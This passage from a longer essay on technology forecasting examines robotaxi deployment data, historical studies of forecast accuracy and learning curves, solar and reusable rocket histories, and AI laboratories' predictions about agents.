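The same reader expected AI to follow the pattern of cars, where software that assists a human driver became common long before software that replaces one. Brooks's lesson is that the meaning of "self-driving car" has changed since 2018, from a family car that took its owner anywhere to a taxi service in certain cities. Musk promised Tesla owners the first kind, so Waymo's success does not fulfil his promise.

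Christiano also compared his car forecast with one about AI. In 2023 he gave roughly a 30% chance that by July 2033 there would be AI with the economic impact of cheap simulations of any human expert. The specialists he consulted about cars had thought 30% was too high, and they were right, whereas the AI researchers whose judgment he most respected thought it was too low. That is some reason to take his AI forecast more seriously than his old one about cars, though he chose which researchers to count.

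## Operating records: robotaxis from demonstration to paid service

Counting cities settled Christiano's bet, but the count doesn't show whether a city has a thousand robotaxis or a few dozen. Operating records are more detailed, with figures on rides, miles, collisions and calls for human help. Waymo publishes some of these figures, and California requires others from any company that carries passengers without a driver.

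### From the autobahn to paid rides

Cars have driven themselves in demonstrations for about four decades. In 1987 a van built by Ernst Dickmanns's group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich steered by camera along an empty stretch of autobahn at more than 90 km/h. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself about 98% of the way while they worked the pedals.

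DARPA then held a series of races for driverless vehicles. In 2004 the best entrant covered about 7 miles of a desert course, and a year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. The Urban Challenge of November 2007 added traffic. Cars from eleven teams, with nobody inside, had to drive about 60 miles on the streets of a disused air base in California, merging, parking and giving way to each other. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon won.

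Google hired several of the leading engineers and started its own project in 2009. Its first goal, which it met in 2010, was to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without a human taking over. Anyone making a clear-path argument then had an excellent prototype to cite, but driverless rides for the public were still ten years away. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, began testing with an empty driver's seat in the Phoenix suburbs in 2017, and started selling rides with a safety driver in late 2018. In October 2020, 13 years after the Urban Challenge, it opened driverless rides to the public there.

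In August 2023 California allowed Waymo and its main rival, Cruise, to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. That October a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The state suspended Cruise's permits within weeks and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

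Waymo's paid rides grew tenfold in 22 months:

| Date | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000, on surface streets only |

The last figure comes from a company statement in Popa (2026), *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. It suggests that growth slowed sharply after March, although Waymo had been aiming for a million rides a week by the end of the year. State data show the same slowdown. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave about 330,000 rides a week in California in April, 288,000 in July and August, and a record 357,000 in September.

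*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) lists at least 3,800 of the cars, more than half of them in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas. Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio had only dozens each. Half a million rides a week from 3,800 cars is about 19 rides per car per day. Zoox, which is much smaller, opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 with free rides in a vehicle that has no steering wheel.

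### Counting nines

Engineers often measure reliability in nines. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's driving software team from 2017 to 2022, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that every nine takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy estimated that his team had added two or three more in about five years.

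Suppose a failure is anything the car cannot handle alone, and count the share of miles without one. Waymo (2026) puts its driving at more than 4 million miles a week, so each level of reliability implies a number of failures:

| Failures | Miles without a failure | Failures a week at 4 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 miles | 99.9% (three nines) | 4,000 |
| One per 10,000 miles | 99.99% (four) | 400 |
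| One per 100,000 miles | 99.999% (five) | 40 |
| One per million miles | 99.9999% (six) | 4 |

A passenger can hardly tell these rows apart. Someone who takes twenty 4-mile rides has about an 8% chance of experiencing a failure in the top row and almost none in the bottom row, so most people who try either car will report no failures. For the operator, 4,000 failures a week is a crisis, while a small team can handle 4. If each additional nine took two years, a team with a 90% prototype would need ten years to reach six nines, and its demonstrations would look finished for most of that time.

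The number of nines depends on the unit and on what counts as a failure. A car that is 99.9% reliable per mile is 99.6% reliable per 4-mile trip. In California in the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. The cars were in 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting any contact, however minor. Waymo therefore has two nines per mile if remote assistance stops count as failures, and five if only collisions do. At 4 million miles a week, those rates would mean about 19,600 remote assistance stops and 24 collisions a week. The service works because a car can usually stop and get help when its software is uncertain.

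Karpathy's rule is one engineer's summary of his experience. Nobody has measured it, and it may be optimistic. A fleet must drive about a million miles to see ten examples of a problem that occurs once in 100,000 miles, and 10 million miles if the problem is ten times rarer. The cost of finding problems would therefore rise tenfold with each nine, unless the company can drive the extra miles more cheaply.

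### What the engineers were doing

Simulation is the main way to make those miles cheaper. Engineers take a real encounter, such as a cyclist swerving round an open car door, and replay it on a computer with changes in speed, distance or timing. They can also check that a new version of the software still does what the old one did well. By 2020 Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and roughly 15 billion in simulation. But simulation works best on problems that someone has met or imagined. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, published by The Star in August 2026, describes cars that, even after all those miles, keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for.

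The hardware had to improve too. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The sensors overlap, so the car can still detect its surroundings when glare blinds a camera. A single lidar unit for Google's early cars cost about $75,000. Waymo later built its own lidar, and its newest design uses 13 cameras and 4 lidars, down from 29 and 5 in the previous one.

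Waymo also maps the lanes, kerbs and signals of each area in detail before it offers rides there. The car compares its sensor readings with the map, which leaves more computing power for things that move. This limits the service to places the company has prepared. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes a process of closed-course trials followed by phases of testing on public roads.

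Remote assistance, the human help that Brooks objected to, handles situations the software cannot resolve. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. With one assistant for more than 40 cars, Waymo has eliminated most of the driver's labour. However, the California count covers only stops, so it may leave out questions that staff answered while a car kept moving.

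Finally, companies needed permission from regulators. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a car may drive without a human driver, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers. In August 2026, the commission let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Texas and Arizona have required much less, which is one reason so many early services started there.

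### Safer than which drivers?

Waymo's main argument for expansion is its safety record. Its June 2026 analysis covers 220 million driverless miles through March in five areas. Compared with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, its cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 82% fewer that injured anyone. The comparison counts every crash regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hits a stopped Waymo from behind.

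Waymo estimates that its cars had 47 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. If that is a 94% reduction, Waymo's cars had about 3 and human drivers would have had about 50. The same calculation gives about 67 airbag crashes for Waymo and about 372 for human drivers. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The obvious objection is that Waymo did the analysis and chose the benchmark. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies must report almost all of theirs, so analysts must adjust the human figures before comparing them. Errors in that adjustment matter most for minor crashes and least for those that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, where the records are better. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan crash researcher whom Waymo quotes, thinks the methods are a serious attempt to account for the difference and that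 the agreement between cities supports the result.

Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers, teenagers and people in 20-year-old cars, so a sober adult in a new car would be harder to beat. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare insurance claims over about 25 million miles. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, Waymo had about 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury. This addresses the objection about old cars, but not the one about drunk drivers.

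It is harder to show that robotaxis reduce deaths. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a car does better, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death, and more if there were any. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in which a speeding driver hit an empty Waymo and other vehicles waiting at a light. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, has long argued that there is too little data to settle whether robotaxis save lives. The data on serious injuries are much stronger, and it would be odd if a car that prevented most of those injuries prevented no deaths.

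A low average crash rate can also hide a repeated driving error. In late 2025 Austin's school district reported that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo recalled its software that December. No child was hurt, so the crash statistics would not have shown the problem.

### Tesla's bet on driver assistance

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that supervised driver assistance does not grow into driverless operation. The two need different engineering. With driver assistance, a person catches the rare failures, so a system that drives 99.9% of miles without one can be pleasant and useful. A driverless car has to handle those failures itself. It must detect when it can't handle a situation and find a safe place to stop, and the company must prove in advance that it will. Improving the average drive does little to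 meet these requirements.

Driver assistance also gets more dangerous in one way as it improves, because people stop watching the road. Google learned this around 2013, when it lent employees cars that drove themselves on freeways. Cameras in the cars recorded employees putting on make-up, plugging in phones and, in at least one case, sleeping. Google dropped the product and aimed only at cars that need no driver.

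Tesla took the opposite approach. It sells driver assistance to ordinary car owners, trains its software on data from their driving, and expects to remove the human driver when the software is good enough. Its cars use cameras without lidar, which keeps their cost down. Its robotaxi service in Austin opened in June 2025 and began carrying passengers without a safety monitor in 2026.

Tesla's reported unsupervised robotaxi mileage rose quickly in 2026, from 380,000 miles in July (Compton 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) to more than a million by early September (Dow 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). For one week in October, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's, but Waymo drove seven times as many nationally (Lambert 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). On 2 December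 Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. It did not explain whether these include miles with a supervisor (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*), so they may not be comparable with September's million.

The clean record in July was weak evidence of safety. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 1.7 airbag crashes per million miles, or about 0.6 in 380,000 miles, so an average driver would have better than even odds of having none over that distance. The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi without steering wheel or pedals, entered service in Austin in September and had eight crashes in two months (Loynds 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). The crashes were less serious than that total suggests. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* (2026), a Turkish report, explains that in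 the four crashes during driverless service the cars were moving at about 8 km/h or less. Both crashes with injuries happened in tests at higher speeds with a driver aboard. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead 2026), a newsletter by a persistent critic of Tesla, is harsher and argues from federal reports that crashes are increasing faster than miles driven.

Musk now sounds cautious. 凤凰网's *马斯克警告Cybercab风险* (2026), a Chinese report of Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, quotes him as saying that staff take over a stuck Cybercab remotely and drive it like a radio-controlled car. Waymo's remote assistants only advise the car. Musk added that Tesla must expand carefully, because it has to be sure the cars can cope with dangerous junctions and complicated railway crossings.

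Dolgov's claim therefore looks too strong if it means that nobody can get from driver assistance to a driverless car. Tesla has done so in parts of Texas, but by adding much of what Waymo has, including limited service areas, a company-run fleet and staff who rescue cars. Tesla planned for the version it sells to owners to become driverless, but that version still has "Supervised" in its name.

### A power cut, empty miles and the freeway ban

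The arithmetic of nines assumes that failures are spread evenly over the week. Waymo's software can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and by the company's count its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. But so many requests for help came at once that day that they overwhelmed its staff. At the California rate, 4 million miles a week would produce about 120 stops an hour. If 1,000 cars in one city each asked one question within ten minutes, requests would arrive about 50 times as fast. To handle such a day, a company would have to employ more staff than it needs on average and pay them to wait the rest of the time.

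Empty driving is a more ordinary limit. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. The share had been falling until then. Each mile with a passenger therefore took nearly two miles of driving, which added electricity use, tyre wear and remote assistance. The company drove 18% more miles than in the previous quarter but gave 3% fewer rides. Hubbard suggests several causes, including a fleet that grew faster than demand and cars still being adapted to new territory. In older studies, human ride-hailing drivers also drove roughly a third or more of their miles empty, so only part of this problem is specific to driverless cars.

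The most serious setback has been on freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. It recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and restarted the rides in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). On 5 November three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

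The DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on all California freeways from 11 November, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". There was no collision or injury on US 101. The regulator acted because the cars had done the same thing again after Waymo made a correction following May. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. Five of 13 areas had them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

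To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It can keep testing with a trained specialist in the car, and there was no report by early December that the DMV had reversed its decision. Anyone planning freeway driving expects roadworks, so the obstacle was known from the start, but Waymo believed its fix worked until it failed on a live freeway.

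### Has the path arrived?

Karpathy thinks self-driving is far from finished. In the same interview where he used driving as a guide to how slowly AI agents might improve, he argued that there are still few cars and that they probably do not yet make money. He also suspected that companies had mostly moved the driver to a remote operations centre rather than removed the driver.

The California figures weaken his last point. With about one remote assistance stop every 200 miles, or every 14 hours of city driving, the cars are far from having a hidden driver. His point about money stands, since Alphabet, Waymo's owner, does not publish Waymo's profit or loss separately. His point about scale also stands. Americans drive about 63 billion miles a week, and Waymo's 4 million are about one mile in 16,000.

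People who had no part in building the system pay for half a million rides a week in cars with nobody at the wheel, most of them presumably for ordinary travel. That meets the definition of deployment for taxi rides on surface streets in about 15 US cities, though it came later than nearly every company promised. Freeway rides went from public service back to supervised testing twice in one year, so they are a pilot at best. Progress toward a privately owned car that can drive itself anywhere is still stalled as of December 2026.

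## Studies of many technologies, and two that arrived: reusable rockets and solar cells

Fusion plants and self-driving cars are famous partly because their promoters missed the dates. Few people remember forecasts about technologies that did arrive, such as cash machines and flat televisions. Some researchers have corrected for this selective memory by counting many technologies together. Reusable rockets and solar cells also belong in the record, because many experts doubted them and both are now in routine use.

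### From prototype to wide use

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, collected dates for 13 successful technologies, because governments wanted to know how soon new inventions could cut emissions. They started the clock at the first laboratory test of a prototype. They stopped it when the number in use, or the installed capacity for power generation, first reached 20% of its peak. The median was 32 years, and about half of the technologies appear here:

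| Technology | First prototype | On the market | Wide use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (US) | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |
| Solar panels on the grid (Germany) | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Nuclear power (France) | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Mobile phone (US) | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
| Video recorder (UK) | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 |
| Cash machine (UK) | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| LCD television (worldwide) | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |

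The median time was 18 years before a product reached the market and 18 years afterwards, so launch typically came only about halfway through the process. Electricity generation technologies took a median of 43 years, and consumer products took 27. Products that replaced something familiar, as LCD televisions did, spread faster than products that needed a new market.

The 32-year median depends on when the study considers each technology to have reached wide use. Americans were still buying more cars every decade, so the study used the 258 million vehicles of 2014 as the peak and dated wide use to 1954, when the country reached 20% of that number. The same calculation done in 1954 would have set the threshold at about 11 million vehicles, which the country reached in the early 1920s, and put the car's time to wide use at under 40 years. The study also counts LED lighting as taking 24 years,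 although LEDs had not reached wide use by its own definition. Leaving them out raises the median to 35.5 years. Other researchers get different answers because they use different endpoints, such as when an energy source supplies 1% of the world's energy.

### How often dated forecasts come true

Data on how long technologies took to develop do not show whether anyone predicted those times. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, recorded nine attributes of old forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon were related to accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones, and forecasts from numerical trends were more accurate than forecasts from opinion. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were better at predicting when. If that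 holds for clear-path arguments, an engineer's belief that a technology will work deserves more trust than the engineer's estimate of when it will arrive.

The study also found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, which contradicts the usual impression that forecasters are optimists. But this finding presumably leaves out predicted events that have not happened, because they have no actual date to compare with the forecast.

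The work belonged to a larger project for the US Defense Department. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing. Muehlhauser paid the same researchers for a follow-up on long-range forecasts, but found the random-guess baseline in both studies unconvincing.

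Kott and Perconti (2018) reported a much more favourable result in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, including some from a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored how far each had come true, and the average was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensing, communications and command scored 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. Albright (2002) found a similar gap in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, which reviewed 100 forecasts that two futurists had made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, but a panel judged fewer than half of all 100 good and timely.

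*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) followed up 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* named between 2001 and 2005. The magazine's editors had consulted experts and predicted that these technologies would soon have a profound impact on the economy. Seven were too vague to check. Of the other 33, four had annual sales above $10 billion by about 2015, and 14 had sales below $100 million.

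| Study | Forecasts | What counts as success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years ahead | The event happens within 30% of the forecast period either side of the date | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more years ahead | The same | 14% |
| Albright | 33 years ahead | A panel judges the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Kott and Perconti | About 20–30 years ahead | A tested system exists anywhere in the world by 2020 | 76% (average score) |
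| Funk | "Soon" | Sales above $10 billion | 12% |

The definition of success probably explains much of the difference between 14% and 76%. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 succeeds only if the event falls between 2014 and 2026, so a technology that arrives in 2005 counts as a miss. Kott and Perconti counted any technology that existed by 2020, however early it arrived. They also counted systems that had passed their tests but that no army used. They chose this standard because armies often buy new weapons only when a war comes, but it means their study gives little evidence about whether people will buy and use a technology that works. They also offer an even looser measure, which counts a forecast as right if it pointed to research that had advanced and was still under way. By that measure 89% of the forecasts were right, but so was almost every fusion forecast since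 the 1950s.

Funk's measure is also harsh because ten to fourteen years is a short time if the typical technology needs 32. Natural language processing, for example, had sales of $1 billion to $5 billion in 2015 and has since produced chatbots.

Forecasters can also be too cautious. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, a mix of specialists and "superforecasters" with proven records, about long-term risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that came due by mid-2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that both groups underestimated AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters more so. A high test score,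 though, is closer to a good prototype than to a product in use.

### Learning rates

Costs leave a better record than events, because someone usually writes down the price every year. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles. That percentage is the learning rate. The formula is

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

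where a is the cost of the first unit and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling the output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b), the form that *Market Integration Pathways for Enhanced Geothermal Systems in Europe* (2025) uses to model the cost of geothermal power.

Suppose the first lamp of a new type costs $1,000 and the learning rate is 20%. Then 2^(−b) is 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. The second lamp costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512, so the cost roughly halves with every three doublings of output. The thousandth lamp costs about $108. To cut the cost by another 20%, the factory has to make another thousand lamps, and the 20% cut after that takes another two thousand.

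How much the cost falls each year therefore depends on how fast production grows. If cumulative output doubles every two years, the lamp gets about 11% cheaper each year. If doubling takes ten years, it gets about 2% cheaper. Small errors in the learning rate also build up. After ten doublings, a 20% rate leaves the cost at 11% of its starting level, and a 15% rate leaves it at 20%.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's rule on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted the formula to the data up to some past year, predicted later costs and compared the predictions with what happened. They did the same for five rival formulas. One that combined output and time fitted the past well but predicted so badly that they dropped it. Wright's rule predicted best. A general version of Moore's law, under which costs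 fall by a fixed percentage every year regardless of output, was a close second.

The two rules nearly tie because production of almost every technology in the collection grew exponentially, and when output doubles at regular intervals the formulas give the same answer. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that Wright's rule was only slightly better. The historical data can therefore barely show whether costs fall because of production or simply with time, which matters to governments deciding whether to buy expensive early panels or batteries. If Wright's rule describes the cause, those purchases make later ones cheaper, but if costs fall with time anyway, a government can wait.

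These methods also give a usable margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that forecast errors for 53 technologies followed a single pattern, so past errors across all of them can be used to estimate the margin of error for any one. The margins are wide. In 2013, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

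*How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes a comparison of structured expert surveys with four formula-based methods on six energy technologies, including nuclear power, wind and solar modules. The formulas' forecasts were closer to the actual 2019 costs than the experts' were. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, reports that all the methods in such a test predicted that costs would fall more slowly than they did.

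### Solar cells

Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and a year later its panels were powering telephone lines in Georgia. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that the cost of solar power has fallen more than a thousandfold since its first commercial use in 1958. The energy it supplies grew by 44% a year for 30 years, doubling about every 23 months. At a 20% learning rate, that growth would cut the cost by about 11% a year, close to the long-run fall of roughly 10% that the paper reports.

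The official projections underestimated how fast solar systems would get cheaper. Governments rely on integrated assessment models, which are computer models of the economy, energy use and climate, to compare climate policies. Way and colleagues gathered 2,905 projections, made by nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the cost actually fell 15% a year. Over the decade, solar systems became 80% cheaper, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

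Solar capacity also grew faster than projected. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments of mostly rich countries, projected about 244 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The world passed that in 2016, and in 2024 alone it added about 600 gigawatts.

The modellers have a partial defence. They call their results projections because each depends on a scenario, much as the 1976 fusion plan tied its dates to funding. They were also working just after a materials shortage had raised solar costs for several years. But even the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and fastest innovation gave costs that were too high. Many models also assumed a minimum price for solar, and actual prices fell below one minimum after another. Way and colleagues know of no evidence for such minimums.

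Another reason for the error is the shape of growth. A successful technology usually follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford thesis, shows that the usual way of fitting such a curve sets the final level too low, and that this bias can persist when 30% of the curve is visible. Using a method based on 120 historical growth curves, Wagenvoort forecasts that solar will supply about 80 trillion kilowatt-hours a year by 2050, comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% range, from 13 to 470 trillion, is so wide that it excludes very little except a collapse. *The future arrived early* (2025), in the trade magazine pv magazine, argues that models still lag behind the real costs of solar panels and batteries.

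Solar panels did, however, miss an older forecast. In the mid-1970s a US government programme set out to produce panels for 50 cents a watt, in 1975 dollars, by the mid-1980s. Panels still cost several times that by then, and they reached the target, after inflation, only around 2010. The engineers had a prototype and a budget, and their forecast was about 25 years too early. Later economists, who had decades of falling prices to look at, were too pessimistic.

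### Falcon 9 and Starship

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, wanted to reuse its rockets. The first stage of its Falcon 9, the booster, carries nine of the ten engines, accounts for most of the cost, and separates within minutes of launch. To recover it, SpaceX keeps some fuel in reserve, relights a few engines to slow the fall, and lands the booster on its legs.

SpaceX developed booster landing in steps. In 2012 and 2013 a test vehicle called Grasshopper took off from a pad in Texas, rose to at most about 740 metres and landed again. From 2013 SpaceX practised on paying flights, steering boosters towards the ocean after they had finished their part of the launch. Two boosters crashed in early 2015 while attempting to land on a floating platform. That December a booster landed upright at Cape Canaveral, and in March 2017 SpaceX relaunched a used one. Failed landings on the paying flights cost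 SpaceX little, because the customer had already paid for the launch and any other company would have lost the booster anyway.

Most of the sceptics accepted that a booster could land but doubted that reusing it would save money. NASA's Space Shuttle was partly reusable, and months of refurbishment between flights had made it very expensive. In 2015 engineers at United Launch Alliance, SpaceX's main American rival, estimated that a booster would have to fly about ten times to break even. Their reasoning was sound, as an example shows. Suppose a throwaway rocket costs $60 million, including $40 million for the booster, and carries 10 tonnes, so that launching a tonne costs $6 million. Reuse adds $4 million a flight for refurbishment and cuts the load to 7 tonnes. If each booster flies twice, the cost is $6.3 million a tonne, more than for the throwaway rocket. If it flies three times, the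 cost falls to $5.3 million. But a factory that builds a third as many boosters loses the benefits of mass production. If each booster then costs twice as much, reuse saves money only from the fifth flight. Reuse also requires enough customers to fill those flights.

SpaceX supplied much of the demand itself. Brooks estimates that about half of the launches since February 2018 have carried the company's own Starlink internet satellites. Falcon 9 flew 46 times in the eight years to January 2018 and 536 times in the next eight, an increase from about 6 launches a year to 67. By the end of 2025, SpaceX had flown one booster more than 30 times. Brooks did not foresee this volume, but he had made no dated prediction about Falcon 9, so his biggest miss in space travel does not appear in his tables of predictions.

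Booster reuse counts as deployed, since NASA and commercial satellite owners routinely launch on used boosters. The plan Musk presented in 2011 had both stages returning to Earth, but SpaceX gave up on recovering Falcon 9's second stage and moved that goal to Starship, a much bigger rocket.

Starship has run late. In 2017 Musk aimed to land two cargo ships on Mars in 2022. The full rocket first flew in April 2023 and exploded. SpaceX has since caught a booster at the launch tower and reused one, but by January 2026 Starship had not gone into orbit. Brooks's predictions for it, which struck many readers in 2018 as pessimistic, have proved too optimistic. SpaceX has been slower with Starship than with the Falcon 9 booster, despite having more money and far more experience. A likely reason is that Falcon 9 was already flying paid missions when SpaceX began landing it, whereas Starship depends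 on a new engine and on an upper stage that must survive re-entry from orbit and fly again.

### Technologies that never reach the lists

Every one of these collections is incomplete, and the gaps bias the record in different directions. Forecasts that nobody wrote down cannot be scored, so a cautious engineer who privately expected robotaxis in 2030 is missing from the record, while Musk's several written forecasts are in it. Successes are missing too. Funk found eight technologies with sales above $10 billion in 2015, among them smartphones and cloud computing, that *Technology Review* had never named as breakthroughs. Kott and Perconti consider such omissions as serious as wrong forecasts, but did not try to count them.

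The date of a "prototype" is just as debatable. Driverless cars took 33 years to reach the public if counted from the autobahn van of 1987, but 13 if counted from the Urban Challenge. Physicists showed in the 1870s that light could produce electricity in selenium, and counting from then would add three-quarters of a century to the 55 years for solar.

The largest gap in this evidence is failed technologies, which Gross and colleagues deliberately left out, partly because good data on them are scarce. Seven of their 13 technologies, about half, reached wide use within 32 years. If, for illustration, 13 other prototypes from the same period never did, the chance of reaching wide use within 32 years was 7 in 26, or 27%.

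Studies of cost curves have the same weakness. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of price and output data, which technologies that fail early don't have. Wagenvoort's data had to cover a complete S-curve. Way and colleagues say that the inflation-adjusted cost of the vast majority of technologies has stayed roughly flat. Equipment for capturing carbon dioxide has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) warns that the strong evidence for learning in solar modules does not carry over to every emerging technology.

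A forecaster who applies solar's 20% to a new invention therefore assumes that the invention belongs to the small group that improves. Using the median of 32 years requires a similar assumption, because it covers only technologies that arrive. Seymour Fox's recollection about textbook teams was cruder than any of these datasets, but it included the 40% of teams that never finished.

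## Controlled tests of AI agents

AI agents are too new to appear in collections of finished technologies. Researchers have instead run many controlled tests, in which they choose the tasks, fix the conditions and score the results. These tests are relevant to forecasts that the heads of AI laboratories have made since 2024.

### What the laboratories forecast

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026. He meant a system that takes on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks and does them "in the way a smart employee would". In January 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do most work as well as people. Altman added that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. In March 2025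 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and in January 2026 he wrote that AI might be only one or two years away from building its successors on its own.

Most of these forecasts are hard to score. A forecast worded with "may" or "as early as" fits any outcome, and Amodei did not specify whose code his 90% referred to. OpenAI has been more precise. In autumn 2025 it set goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had reached the first goal on time, by its own measurements. It described an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The users are colleagues of the people who built the system, so its use is closer to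 a pilot than to deployment.

These forecasts easily fit the four premises of a clear-path argument. Agents already complete software tasks that would take a skilled person hours. The known obstacles include longer tasks, reliability, memory and work that needs judgment. Bigger models and more training have steadily reduced these obstacles, and the forecasters expect that to continue. They also expect customers to pay, because the laboratories' own staff already use agents all day. Controlled tests can check whether agents perform the core task and how fast they are improving. They are much weaker evidence that the list of obstacles is complete, because a test contains only the difficulties its designers thought of. They also can't show whether people will keep using the product.

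Laboratories were calling 2025 the year of agents, but Karpathy, the former Tesla engineer, said in his October 2025 interview that he thought this would be the decade of agents. Asked why nobody yet employed an agent as they would an intern, he said agents were not intelligent enough, could not operate a computer as people do, and could not remember what someone had told them. He thought all of these problems were solvable. He based his ten-year estimate partly on how AI predictions had turned out over the roughly 15 years he had watched them, which makes it a rough version of the outside view.

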